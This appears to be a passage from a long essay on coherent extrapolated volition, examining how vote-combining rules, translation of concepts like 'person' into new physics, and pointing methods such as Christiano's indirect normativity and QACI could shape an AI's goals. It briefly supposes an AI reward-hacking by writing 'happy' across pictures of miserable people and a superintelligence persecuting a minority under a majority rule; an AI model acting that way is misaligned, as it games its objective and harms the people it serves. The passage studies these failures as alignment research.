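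One of the familiar mappings is the Condorcet rule, under which an option wins if it would beat every other option in a head-to-head vote. Suppose 51 per cent of people agree about everything and would mildly prefer the AI to hurt the other 49 per cent. An AI following this rule would do so. The rule is less dangerous in human politics, because a majority that barely cares won't risk a civil war to persecute a minority, whereas a superintelligence could persecute the minority at no risk to the majority.

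Another rule rescales everyone's preferences so that they vary by the same amount, then adds them up. Cederborg imagines a man, Bob, who wants exactly one outcome and considers all the others equally worthless. If there are N possible outcomes, rescaling puts Bob's favourite roughly √N units above the rest. For a person who loves half the outcomes and hates the other half, the gap between the two halves is 2 units. Bob alone would outweigh eight billion such people once N passed about 2.6 × 10²⁰, and a superintelligence would have far more options than that.

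The third rule adapts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal of a parliament of delegates for people unsure which ethical theory is right. In the version applied to CEV, each person has a delegate, and the delegates bargain knowing that if they fail, a randomly chosen one decides everything. Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as the others' heaven is good. If bargaining fails, an ordinary person has a 99 per cent chance of +1 and a 1 per cent chance of −100, which averages −0.01. That is slightly worse than getting nothing, so the other 99 per cent would give up everything in return for a promise not to torment them. The parliament may be safer in its original setting because, as Cederborg points out, people sometimes want to hurt one another, but delegates for one person's moral theories seldom would.

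This last example comes from a 2023 note on Arbital, in which Yudkowsky accepts the problem and credits Cederborg with finding it. He adds that anyone who can't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, is "not reliably smart enough to implement CEV".

All three examples depend on unusual preferences, and no one knows whether people would still have them after extrapolation. If everyone wanted the same thing, all three rules would choose it. Yudkowsky's requirement of coherence would also block some of the worst cases, since a 51 per cent majority strongly opposed by the other 49 per cent is not broad agreement. But that requirement is part of a combining rule, and people who would gain from a different rule could ask why the programmers chose this one.

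Cederborg's own requirement raises the same question. He argues that a safe AI must give each person meaningful influence over which preferences about that person it adopts. In his example, everyone except one man wants the AI to change him so that he no longer enjoys cracking his knuckles. Everyone, including him, agrees that this is what the group wants, and nobody has any special view about individual rights. An AI that follows the group would change him, while one that meets Cederborg's requirement would leave him alone. Many people would prefer the second AI, but they would be taking a side in an old moral argument about individuals and majorities.

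### Asking a wiser person to choose

The programmers might try to avoid the choice by extrapolating one sensible person, Tim, and letting him define how to combine everybody's volitions. Cederborg objects that Tim would have to choose a definition, because humanity has no independently existing will for him to describe. If it did, Tim's cleverness would help him describe it correctly, and might even make up for mistakes in how the programmers extrapolated him. But someone else could find his choice horrifying even if he made no technical error, so faults in the extrapolation "cannot be counted on to self correct".

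Telling Tim to pick the rule that an ideal Tim would pick doesn't help, because the extrapolated Tim is the programmers' definition of an ideal Tim. Whatever he picks will meet that standard.

Delegation may still be useful, though this argument shows that it isn't neutral. Cederborg and Yudkowsky used ordinary moral judgement to find fault with the parliament. A wiser Tim might find faults they missed, and he might well do better than the programmers. The result would still depend on Tim's moral views and on the programmers' idea of what makes someone wiser.

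A commenter on Cederborg's post expects the first powerful AIs to follow instructions, and hopes people could use them to work out later designs. Cederborg answers that an AI able to say what humanity deeply values must already have some way of combining people's values. An AI without one may still be a helpful assistant, but it can't notice when it is leading its users towards a bad rule for combining them.

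### The two physicists

The main reply to this argument is that people who disagree about an answer can still agree on a method. Arbital gives the example of two physicists, Millikan, who thinks an electron has a mass of 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and Nannikan, who thinks it is 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴ grams. Neither wants an AI with the other's number built in, and both would dislike a compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ grams. But they might agree to give the AI the rules of probability and a preference for simple hypotheses, and let it work out the mass from the evidence. In the same way, people who disagree about morality might agree to an AI that extrapolates everyone's volition. Arbital notes that agreeing is easier before the AI has produced an answer.

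Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition: A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics*, also defends specifying a method instead of a list of values. He argues that programming in a particular moral theory would face "numerous philosophical and immediate ethical difficulties", and that it is better to build a system that discovers what goals people would, on reflection, want it to have. He acknowledges that parts of the proposal are underspecified. This defence can survive the four-step argument, since programmers who write a list of values also have to define their words, and they make many more moral choices. A few moral choices in the definition of CEV could be acceptable, provided they don't settle most of what matters.

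The electron analogy needs more than this, because it suggests that the choice of method won't favour anybody's answer. Suppose the physicists agree to prefer simple hypotheses but disagree about what "simple" means. Millikan's definition makes his value a thousand times more likely than Nannikan's at the start, and Nannikan's definition does the reverse. If Millikan is right and each measurement is ten times likelier on his value than on Nannikan's, then after six measurements even Nannikan's method favours Millikan's value by a thousand to one. The disagreement about "simple" stops mattering because the physicists can keep collecting evidence that doesn't depend on what either of them means by the word.

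In CEV, the closest thing to a measurement is what the extrapolated people conclude, and the AI needs the disputed definitions to find that out. With Fred's 200 copies, the AI gets 201 to 99 if it counts each copy as a person, or 1 to 99 if it counts Fred and his copies as one. Collecting more opinions and counting them in the same two ways wouldn't make the totals agree. So the analogy fails when a disputed term also determines what counts as evidence.

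Letting coherent extrapolated volition define its own terms works better when different definitions give the same result. If people would oppose torture under every reasonable method of extrapolation, nobody has to decide which method is best. Ordinary facts can also correct some definitions. If an AI's model of Fred keeps predicting that he will ask for tea and he keeps asking for coffee, the programmers can improve the model without a moral debate.

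A moral truth independent of what anyone wants might serve the same role as the electron, if better-informed people were better at detecting it. Arbital instead identifies what is right, for a given speaker at a given time, with the extrapolated volition of that speaker's brain, so the moral answer still depends on what "extrapolated" means. Carlsmith considers borrowing standards of reasoning from science, where people can check which standards work. He asks why simplicity should count in favor of an ethical theory just because it does in physics, if ethics has no independent truth for the simpler theory to match.

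The physicists also gain nothing from one definition of "simple" over another, apart from winning the argument. But someone choosing between equal weights and weights based on influence may know exactly which would give them more power. The fact that the AI hasn't produced an answer yet helps less if people can already predict whom each definition will favour.

### How strong the claim is

In its weakest form, the claim that CEV's definitions settle moral questions is that people disagree about how to apply some of its terms. That is almost certainly true, but most useful words have disputed cases, and courts apply them anyway.

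A stronger claim is that the disputes change what the AI does. Fred's copies and Cederborg's combining rules show how this could happen, given certain preferences, but not how often it would. Nobody has extrapolated a person, and perhaps better-informed people would agree about nearly everything important. The claim is also more plausible for some terms than others. A disputed combining rule can affect every decision on which people differ, while a dispute over exactly when a dying person stops being alive would probably affect very few of the people consulted.

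The strongest claim is that the disputes are as deep as moral ones, so that people who knew all the relevant facts and had heard the same arguments would still disagree. The regress shows only that programmers have to choose a definition. A country also has to choose which side of the road to drive on, and nobody thinks there is a deep moral truth about that. Whether a term is as contested as a moral question depends on the term, and the question of which part of Fred should control the rest already looks like a moral one.

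Philosophers haven't settled how to idealise an agent. Reitsma (2026), in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, raises two objections to Marko Jurjako's account, which bases people's reasons for action on an idealised agent, and one of the objections appeals to a simpler form of subjectivism. But disagreement among specialists is only modest evidence that a question is deep, since they also argue about words that everyone else uses without trouble. Surveys can test more directly whether people disagree about identity as much as they do about morality.

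Even a shallow dispute can be dangerous. Almost nobody would defend the random-dictator rule once someone explained how the parliament could let 1 per cent of people take everything. But according to Cederborg, that version of CEV was fairly popular for years before anyone noticed the problem.

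## The case that old concepts can be carried into a new physics

People talked about water for thousands of years before chemists discovered that it is H₂O, and they were referring to the same substance all along. If "person" can also keep referring to the same things after a scientific revolution, the programmers of CEV don't need to know what people are ultimately made of. They can use the word in its ordinary sense and leave the AI to work out what it refers to in a better theory of the world.

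In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky argues that if X turns out to consist of Y, people should by default feel about Y as they felt about X. (A utility function gives each possible state of the world a number, higher for states that an agent prefers.) He imagines a species that values warmth in the world for its own sake, and not just the feeling of being warm. Its scientists then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The species could despair because warmth is not a basic ingredient of the universe, or it could decide that warmth is made of parts, as a sock is made of threads, and go on valuing it. Yudkowsky recommends the second response.

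He offers this as advice about what to value, not as a description of how minds work. He admits that a creature that stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent as one that kept caring, so consistency doesn't favour either. He argues instead that someone who is still confused will probably find it more sensible to keep her values than to end up valuing nothing. His examples of ideas that need this treatment include "extrapolating their volition", so he applies the advice to CEV's own vocabulary too.

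Some cases are less straightforward. If the species had also prized the heat of chili peppers, believing it to be the same thing as the heat of a fire, its members would now have to decide whether to value both. If they had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and had built a moral theory around it, Yudkowsky would have them start again from their original liking for warmth rather than search for the nearest thing to caloric.

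He has no firm rule for when to go back like this. Alice believes in private property and then learns that property is made of atoms. An AI extrapolating her volition could keep her theory and apply it to atoms, or it could discard all her explicit theories and rebuild from her feelings about ownership and reward. He thinks either might be reasonable, but nobody can yet compute which would give a horrifying result, so he suggests letting one person look at the outcome and say yes or no. Whoever writes the initial dynamic therefore has to decide how to translate old concepts as well as what to extrapolate.

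### De Blanc's method

De Blanc turns translation into a calculation. He represents each model of the world as a finite list of states that the agent can't see directly. At each step the agent acts, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state. The agent then receives an observation that depends on the new state. The whole model consists of a table of transition probabilities for each action (T) and one table of observation probabilities (A).

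The agent has an old model, O₀, and a more accurate one, O₁. Its goal is a number U attached to each state of O₀. To carry the goal across, it does the following:

1. It looks for a map, φ, from the new states to the old ones. The map can be uncertain, so that a new state corresponds to one old state with probability 0.5 and to another with probability 0.5.
2. It looks for a map back, which de Blanc writes as φ⁻¹ although it needn't be an exact inverse.
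3. It tests the two maps by using each model to imitate the other. It translates a new state into the old model, predicts there what an action will do, and translates the prediction back. The result should match what the new model predicts directly. The agent does the same in the opposite direction, and checks that the two models also predict the same observations.
4. It measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero when the probabilities q match the probabilities p and grows as q becomes a worse substitute for p.
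5. It chooses the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch, and scores each new state by the value of the old state that φ assigns to it, taking an average if there are several.

The quantity it minimises, with a sum over actions x, is

Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

(The paper prints the last two terms with an extra factor that makes the sizes of the tables incompatible. This version follows de Blanc's description in words.)

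In his worked example, the agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand on the one at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns there are five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them by small changes. It found several local optima, meaning maps that no small change would improve, and he reports the best result from ten runs. The last column of the table applies the same map to a goal he doesn't consider, standing in the left half of the old corridor.

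| New square | Matching old square | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the left half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the goal de Blanc chose, the answer is that the agent should stand at the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. He adds that translating into the other model and back nearly recovers the original information. That is true at the ends, but the new third square, translated into the old model and back, has only a 0.276 probability of coming out as itself.

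The goal of standing in the left half shows that a new model can contain cases that a concept's old boundary didn't settle. The old corridor had no middle square, so nobody had to decide whether one counts as left. The method gives the middle square about half the value, which is a reasonable compromise, but someone who wanted to be in the left half might say that the square isn't in it. If U were instead 1 for states in which something is a person and 0 for states in which it isn't, then in a new state with a score of 0.503 that thing would count as about half a person. Somebody would still have to decide whether it gets half a vote.

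Values also play no part in how the method chooses the map. De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, so the names of the states make no difference. Suppose the old model has one state in which Fred is present and another in which a perfect imitation has taken his place, and nothing the agent could do or observe would distinguish them. Swapping the two would leave the total mismatch the same. But the swap matters a great deal if the goal is to help Fred and not the imitation, and de Blanc gives no rule for choosing between equally good maps.

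He also acknowledges that the method assumes the agent keeps the same sensors and possible actions, and that both models have finitely many states and equal time steps. It would take too much computation for large models. He calls it ad hoc and hopes others will improve on it. Still, it shows that an explicit rule can carry a goal from one ontology to another, at least when the two ontologies are as similar as two corridors.

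### One successor or several

In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) use the title term for the ability to take a concept defined in one context and safely extend it to a more general one. Stuart Armstrong, a co-author, had discussed the idea in episode 18 of AXRP (2022), a podcast about AI safety research. He describes a range of difficulty, from a car painted a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to a complete change of ontology, where it may be unclear what to do. A collection of posts, also titled *Concept Extrapolation*, gives the example of defining "human beings" in terms of quantum fields.

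Armstrong thinks that old concepts sometimes have one real successor and sometimes several. Relativity changed the concept of energy, but the later concept clearly continues the earlier one. The everyday idea of temperature, as in "it feels hot today", has two successors. One is the physicists' quantity, which relates a body's energy to its entropy, and the other is the felt warmth that neuroscientists study. He warns that physics may make single successors seem more common than they are, perhaps because physicists discarded the others.

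The derivative is a clear mathematical example of a concept with two successors. Differentiating a function gives its rate of change. A half-order derivative, applied twice, should amount to ordinary differentiation. Both standard definitions use a half-order integral, (1/√π)∫₀ᵗ f(s)/√(t − s) ds. The Riemann–Liouville definition takes this integral first and then differentiates, while the Caputo definition differentiates first and then takes the integral. When extended to other orders, the two definitions agree with each other and with ordinary calculus at every whole number.

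The Riemann–Liouville and Caputo definitions give different half-order derivatives of the constant 1. Riemann–Liouville takes the half-order integral of 1, which is 2√(t/π), and differentiates it to get 1/√(πt). Caputo differentiates 1 first to get 0, and the half-order integral of 0 is also 0. Applying either operation a second time gives 0, the correct first derivative of a constant, so this test doesn't show which definition is right. Mathematicians choose the one that suits their purpose, and prefer Caputo's, for instance, where a constant should have no rate of change. With "person", people may disagree about the purpose as well as the definition. Two definitions could fit all the familiar cases even though one gives a new kind of being a full vote and the other gives it none.

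The possible successors are hard even to list in advance. Armstrong describes a simple image task in which a program learns to label a picture of two zeros, one above the other, as "zero", and a picture of two ones as "one". People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but every curve of every digit would also work as a feature. The program doesn't have to choose between upper and lower until it is shown a zero above a one, or between left and right until it is shown digits whose left and right halves don't match. In the same way, nobody needed to choose between body and memory as the basis of "person" until they imagined the two being separated.

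Armstrong concludes that no theory guarantees either success or failure. His favourite example of success in morality is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which went well beyond what the writers intended. This is encouraging, though the people who call it a success grew up with the result. A defender of translation needs only some way to tell better extensions of "person" from terrible ones, which people can often do without being able to define the word.

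*The Specification Trap* (2025) is more pessimistic about static value alignment, in which designers fix an AI's values in advance. It argues that widespread use of AI changes what words such as "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean, and that retraining a system on new judgements won't solve this if people express those judgements in the old vocabulary. Its examples are debatable. Giving useful advice is harder when AI-generated misinformation is widespread, but "helpful" may still mean what it did, just as "warm" keeps its meaning when a coat is warm enough for May but not for January. CEV also consults people, who can adjust their vocabulary. But the words in its own definition stay fixed until the first rewrite, so the argument applies more to those words than to the values the AI finds.

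### Keeping the old picture and patching it

A sceptic can reply that people have never really translated their values into physics. Imagine a robot that collects spare change around the house, whose model of the world contains coins, sofas, people and pets. If someone replaces that model with modern particle physics, the program crashes, because the robot's goal refers to coins and the new model contains none. People who learn physics don't break down in this way, but perhaps only because they keep their everyday model of the world.

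On this view, people go on dividing the world into themselves, other people and inert matter, and treat pain as though it were a label attached to somebody. They add physics where it is useful. A doctor who learns how nerves carry signals still sees her patients as people, and uses the chemistry to choose a drug. She never has to decide exactly which movements of particles are pain, or which are her. Even a believer who loses her faith has an easier task than defining people in terms of particles, because she removes God from a picture that still contains herself, her neighbours and everything else.

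If that is right, the long survival of "person" alongside modern physics is only weak evidence that the concept translates well, because nobody has tried to translate it. There may be no translation principled enough to satisfy people who dislike arbitrary choices in morality. An AI that reasons entirely in terms of quantum states couldn't patch its picture as the doctor does, so it would need an explicit account of what a patient is.

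A defender can answer that the doctor's values were about the physical world all along. Light from a patient reaches her eyes, her brain forms a picture of the patient, and she makes a judgement about the picture. Together, those steps lead from arrangements of particles to judgements, even if she can't describe the particles. Better physics only shows her how the steps work. She may dislike some of what she finds and want to improve it, but her values still refer to something throughout.

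This answer is persuasive for states of the world that brains like hers encounter, but much weaker for states that would leave her without a clear picture to judge, such as one mind spread over many machines. So patching may be a good policy as long as the new physics leaves ordinary life unchanged. Discoveries in physics usually do, because the world already worked that way while people were learning to use the word "person". Three possible revisions of physics test the limits of this policy.

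### Quantum branching

If the many-worlds interpretation is correct, Fred will have a great many successors by tomorrow, each in a different branch. This is a problem for the term "person", because CEV depends on what Fred would want and assumes that he has one future in which to learn and grow. The number of Freds would also increase every second if we counted them naively.

Yudkowsky already allows for Fred having no single future. He writes that quantum uncertainty may leave no definite answer, even in principle, about what people would decide, so the AI should work with a range of possibilities and look for predictable features of the result. For example, it might be 99 per cent confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78 and 82 per cent of the population agreeing on something. It wouldn't then need to know what any particular Fred concludes.

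Quantum theory also offers a natural answer to the counting problem, because it gives each branch a weight equal to the ordinary probability of that outcome. When a branch divides, the weights of the new branches add up to the weight of the old one. The theory gives no similarly definite number of branches, since they separate gradually and the count depends on how finely one describes them. If the AI divides Fred's share of influence among his successors by weight, together they have the same share he had before branching, and for this purpose branching works like ordinary chance.

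Some people would still object that a branch with a small weight contains whole people. Suppose a plan saves everybody in branches with 90 per cent of the weight and kills everybody in the rest. If there is only one world, the plan is a gamble that might kill nobody, but if there are many, it certainly kills some people. Whether that makes the plan worse is a serious moral question. The AI can find Fred and the others without answering it, so it can ask them.

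### A universe with duplicates

If space is infinite and matter is arranged in it more or less at random, any arrangement that fits into a finite region, including the Earth and everyone on it, will turn up again elsewhere. This creates a problem for the term "humanity". If programmers define the extrapolation base by description, as all humans who exist today, it includes the duplicates and countless people who are nearly the same but have different opinions.

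If the base includes infinitely many people who would say yes to a proposal and infinitely many who would say no, the percentage who agree has no definite value. If the AI alternates between yes and no as it counts, the share of yes votes approaches a half. If it counts two yeses for every no, the share approaches two-thirds, even though it counts exactly the same people. Coherence can't mean broad agreement in such a population, because the amount of agreement depends on the order of counting.

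If the universe contains many exact duplicates of Earth, an AI could still consult only the people on its own planet. It couldn't tell which Earth it was on, but it wouldn't need to, because each copy of the AI could consult the people around it and act where it was. De Blanc's rule wouldn't pick out the right planet, since duplicates have the same structure, but programmers can specify a place as well as a structure.

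Finitely many exact duplicates of the whole Earth would do no harm even if the AI counted them, because they would multiply both sides of every disagreement equally. With ten such Earths, a vote of five billion to three billion becomes 50 billion to 30 billion. If Fred alone used a machine to copy himself, only his side would grow. The people of this Earth might still want the AI to care about the interests of distant duplicates, and they can decide that after it has consulted them.

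### No single present

According to special relativity, observers moving relative to each other disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. The term "existing" therefore fails, because without a single present there is no single list of the people alive in it.

For people on Earth, the disagreement about which events are simultaneous is tiny. If one observer regards two events a distance L apart as simultaneous, an observer moving past at a speed v, much lower than the speed of light c, will put them about vL/c² apart in time. For opposite sides of the Earth and an observer moving at 30 kilometres per second, roughly the Earth's speed around the Sun, that is about four millionths of a second. However fast an observer moves, two events on opposite sides of the Earth that the observer regards as simultaneous can be at most about 0.04 seconds apart on the Earth's clocks. There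 are roughly six births and deaths a second worldwide, so on average only about a quarter of a birth or death would fall within even that gap, and programmers could choose any clock they liked.

This would matter over greater distances. If people had settled a planet 100 light years away, observers passing each other at a tenth of the speed of light would disagree by about ten years about who was alive there "now". The programmers could use the Earth's clocks, but the AI would then have to consult settlers it couldn't yet observe. Or they could include the settlers whose light was reaching the Earth when they switched the AI on. All observers would agree on that list, but it would describe people as they were a century earlier, and many of them would probably be dead by the Earth's clocks. "Existing today" would have two successors, as temperature did, and the choice between them would determine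 which generation the AI consulted.

Some philosophers go further and conclude from relativity that past and future people exist as fully as present ones. A defender can reply that the programmers meant people alive at a certain date and can write that instead.

### Whether a wrong translation would show

Yudkowsky considers an extreme version of the worry about unknown physics, in which people make moral judgements using "hidden superpowers of carbon atoms" that no silicon computer could match. He replies that the AI would then be unable to predict those judgements, and the attempt would fail "early, visibly, and harmlessly". He says it would fail in the same way if the AI could predict people well, but predicted that they wouldn't want a machine without an immortal soul to predict them.

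This is a good answer for physics that affects what people say and do, but it doesn't cover the three revisions above. Fred orders tea whether or not he has duplicates in a distant galaxy, so an AI could predict his order perfectly while misunderstanding what "person" ought to mean. De Blanc's method has the same limitation, because it chooses maps by how well they predict. An AI can know exactly which square of the corridor it will reach next and still be wrong about whether the middle square counts as left.

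LessWrong's wiki entry *Ontological Crisis* warns that such changes "could go undetected until they go wrong". In Armstrong's example, an AI learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them, and of unsmiling people with the word "sad". Its goal could depend on the faces or on the words, and both versions fit everything it has seen. The difference matters once the AI can change the text, since it could then earn its reward by writing "happy" across a picture of someone miserable. Armstrong wants the AI to notice that the faces and words no longer match, and to produce a candidate goal for each.

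CEV could borrow this idea. The AI would extrapolate humanity under each plausible translation of "person", "humanity" and "existing", and compare the results before acting. If they disagreed, it could stop. For people who all live on one planet, the different clocks would almost certainly give the same result. But the comparison can only catch an error if the list of translations includes a better one, and Armstrong's digits show how many candidates even a simple picture allows. A short list might leave out the right meaning. If the list were long enough, almost any result would probably change under some translation, and the AI would never act.

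## The case for pointing at people or teaching the concept instead of defining it

Programmers could avoid writing the list of possible translations by keeping words like "person" out of the AI's goal. A customer who can't define a croissant can still buy one by pointing at it, and a child learns the word from examples. Similarly, programmers could point the AI at one particular human, or at a record that human left behind, and have it use whatever that human decides. Or they could teach the AI the ordinary concept of a person and rely on it to apply the concept.

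### A brain with centuries to think

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, proposed pointing at a single brain. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to work out what to value, as CEV does, instead of the values themselves. The proposal has four steps:

1. Make a mathematical model of one person's brain, say Fred's.
2. Specify, just as exactly, a simulated environment where the modelled Fred can think for centuries, with powerful resources to help him.
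3. Define U as the utility function that he eventually settles on.
4. Build an AI that tries to maximise U.

A record can pick Fred out without defining what a person is, much as a photograph can pick out a face that nobody has described. If scientists had detailed scans of his brain and a log of what he saw and did, they could define a model of him as the simplest program that reproduces the whole record.

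They wouldn't have to run the program, or even find it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post critical of the idea, compares U to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. That description fits exactly one number, although nobody could find it by counting. A superintelligence might still estimate U well enough to act on it. For example, it could be confident that Fred wouldn't end up wanting a universe of paperclips, long before it knew what he would want.

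Christiano claims that, to his knowledge, this was the first precise goal to meet a "not terrible" bar, meaning that an AI pursuing it without restrictions wouldn't obviously cause a disaster. He doesn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

One weakness is that the simplest program that fits the record may match Fred on every recorded day and differ from him afterwards. The scientists can't record how he thinks on day 40,000 of a retreat, about 110 years in, so the definition relies on the program being right about a kind of life that nobody has lived.

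The blog post's main objection is about what to leave out of the model. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at reasoning, so perhaps the modelled Fred should never be hungry. But having been hungry also helps people sympathise with others who suffer. As a compromise, he could get hungry but make no decisions until he had eaten. The blogger thinks best on a walk or lying face down on a couch, so a model might also have to include legs and a couch. On this argument, each simplification is a moral choice that looks technical, and "what is right and wrong?" has turned into "how long do we run the simulation?".

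That last question might not matter if Fred's views eventually settled, as the post concedes they might. The details of the model would also hardly matter if one utility function stood out so clearly that almost anyone would find it, given enough time. The post treats this as possible but too uncertain to bet the future on. If Fred settled on a function slightly different from the best one, an AI that maximized it could still produce a very different world.

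The people around Fred may affect his conclusions as much as his appetite does. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* likes Christiano's design because it assumes little about what morality is, but suggests that people's fundamental norms leave their moral views very underdetermined and that the status games they take part in settle much of what remains. If so, Fred might reach different conclusions with nobody to impress than he would in a busy town, even with the same brain and the same facts.

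A later version of the proposal asks what future humans would say if they were living in the real world under an AI's protection, rather than spending centuries in a simulation. Each of them describes the future they want for themselves, and can pass the question on to a later person. But one of these people may grow wiser and conclude that something in her past was a mistake. If she reports this, the AI may steer towards a different future in which she never exists, so she has a reason to say that everything is fine.

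Christiano's original design also leaves open whose brain to use. The blog post predicts that this choice would be extremely controversial, and suggests modelling many people, possibly everyone, and looking for a consensus. It says this begins to resemble CEV, and favors it as more democratic. If the programmers pointed at everyone, they would not have to define "person" for each individual, but they would still have to decide whom to point at and how to combine the answers.

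### Finding a file in a universe

The question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, points at a computer file instead of a brain. Fred's computer shows him a question from the file, he works on it for a while, and he saves an answer. The AI then figures out what answer he would have saved if the file had contained a different question, such as how to score the AI's possible actions. *The QACI alignment plan table of contents* lists some writings on using QACI to implement CEV.

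Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, set out the mathematics. They did the work at Orthogonal, a research organisation that plans to write down a formal goal and then design an AI to pursue it. The difficulty is in telling the AI which file they mean, when all it has to begin with is a way of describing possible universes. They call the contents of a file a "blob" and look for it with a pair of programs:

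- The program f takes a complete state of the world, ω, and separates the blob b from everything else, τ. In symbols, f(ω) = (b, τ).
- The program g takes any other blob b′ of the same length and combines it with τ, which gives a state of the world with b′ in the file.
- Applying f to this new state must recover b′ and the same τ, whatever b′ is.

Suppose the entire world were the eight digits 10110100, and the blob were the 11 in the third and fourth places. Then f reads the 11, and g can replace it with 00, giving 10000100. In a real universe, f would have to read a computer's memory from a description of all the physics around it.

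Many pairs of programs would pass this test, so the method gives each a weight. Simpler pairs get more weight, and the weight also includes the amount of history that the changed world shares with the real one, divided by the programs' combined running time. A pair that changes Fred's question and little else therefore counts for more than one that rewrites his childhood.

The AI then follows the changed world forward and looks for Fred's answer. The answer file must begin with a tag calculated from both the answer and the new question. The tag is 2³¹ bits long (about 268 megabytes), so a match is very unlikely to be an accident. The tag should also rule out changes to unused copies of the question file. If the AI changed a backup that Fred never opened, he would answer the old question, and no answer with the right tag would appear.

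QACI deals well with the revisions of physics that cause trouble for "person", because its definition ranges over everything that an idealised quantum computer could simulate. That should include our universe even if we have its physics wrong. Leake and Persson expect a quantum universe's separate states to correspond to Everett branches, which their method weights automatically. But the file still has to be findable, and *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, an earlier version, accepts that a program for extracting it would return "garbage" in the great majority of other worlds. The hope is that the cases where the program works will outweigh the noise.

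The mathematics also includes no check on who is at the keyboard, so if Steve takes over the computer after the question arrives, the AI gets Steve's answer. Somebody could also try to divert the search by planting copies of the original file elsewhere. Leake and Persson's method is meant to prevent this by favouring the occurrence of the file that is closest in time, and by using other data, collected before and after the question, to help the AI work out where it is.

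If more than one location remains plausible, the AI has to combine the answers. Suppose it gives 70 per cent of the weight to Fred's answer and 30 per cent to an impostor's. Fred scores action X at 0.9 and action Y at 0.6, while the impostor scores X at 0 and Y at 1.

| Action | Fred's score (weight 0.7) | Impostor's score (weight 0.3) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0 | 0.63 |
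| Y | 0.6 | 1 | 0.72 |

The AI would choose Y, although Fred prefers X and is probably the right man. Leake and Persson suggest either averaging the scores or using a bargaining rule that limits threats between them, but they haven't settled on either. So even a method that points at one man may need a rule for combining wishes.

QACI reduces the problem of how Fred changes as he thinks. His answer can be a piece of mathematics in which he is asked further questions, each time starting from the same moment in his life. If a round lasted a day, a thousand rounds would produce a thousand Freds, each reading the previous one's notes and none more than a day older than the original. This avoids the question of whether he would still be himself after centuries of thought. But a day may be too short for him to understand the accumulated notes, and small misunderstandings could add up. Fred might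 also answer with a program that simulates him for centuries, which would raise the question again.

Fred can't avoid the word "person" either. His final answer has to be a formula that scores actions, and if he wants the AI to avoid harming people, he has to write a formula that picks them out. In that sense, pointing passes the definition to Fred, who may do it better than the programmers could because he can take as many rounds as he likes.

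### Teaching in layers

In an example on Arbital, somebody asks for orange juice, but the juice in the refrigerator is poisonous. A helpful friend wouldn't need a definition of "juice" that excluded poison to know not to bring it.

Arbital's suggestion that the AI learn what its programmers mean before it attempts CEV relies on this kind of understanding. The suggestion has three layers. The bottom layer is a goal-learning system, an AI that programmers can teach a goal instead of writing it out in full. The programmers use it to teach the middle layer, the goal of doing what they know they mean, which Arbital describes as too complicated to specify formally. The top layer is CEV, which the programmers tell the AI to carry out once it has learned that goal.

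People recognise one another without a theory of personal identity, and an AI that learned the concept of a person from them could presumably do the same. But it could learn only what its programmers know they mean. If Fred has 200 running copies and the programmers have never decided how to count them, there may be no answer for the AI to learn. It should then ask the programmers, who would have to decide. They would at least notice that they were making a choice, which they might not if they had written a definition years earlier.

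If the AI learns from behaviour, it also has to separate what people want from how well they pursue it. If Fred always orders tea, he may want tea and be good at getting what he wants, or he may hate tea and always choose whatever he likes least. Maximising a score R produces the same choices as minimising −R, so more observations of Fred can't separate the two explanations. A preference for simpler explanations doesn't help much either, because these two differ by little more than two minus signs.

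We wouldn't take the tea-hating Fred seriously because we already have views about how people make mistakes. Programmers could give the AI those views, but they would then be telling it which of Fred's choices express his wishes and which are errors. CEV needs much the same judgement to extrapolate him. Christiano's design and QACI avoid this difficulty by using what Fred finally writes down instead of inferring his wishes from his café orders.

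### Values about things in people's heads

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls a further difficulty the pointers problem. People's values refer to things in their models of the world, and those things may have no counterpart outside the models. For example, someone who believes in ghosts may want the ghosts to be happy. An AI could predict everything that person does using a more accurate model that contains nothing corresponding to a ghost.

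One response is that there is no difficulty, since she can want ghosts to be happy if there are any. That seems right when ghosts are a small part of her life. It is less convincing for a community that justifies almost everything it does by the happiness of its dead ancestors. If its members lose this belief, as the believer in God lost hers, they might:

- abandon every value that depended on the ancestors;
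- keep the same values without that justification;
- adopt a more abstract idea of honouring ancestors; or
- keep most of their values and drop those that the belief had distorted.

These lead to different lives, and a complete description of the physical world wouldn't tell the AI which to choose for them.

People exist, unlike ghosts, but an AI might predict the world well using categories that don't divide it into persons, so the programmers can't assume that its model contains a single item for them to point at. An AI could instead find out which concepts people use, adjust them in ways that people would endorse on reflection, and apply the adjusted versions. This would work for most words. People can want a table, and can say whether a new object is close enough to one, even if tables aren't a basic ingredient of physics. But with "person", the AI has to know whose reflection counts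 before it can adjust the concept, which brings back the question of how to count Fred's copies.

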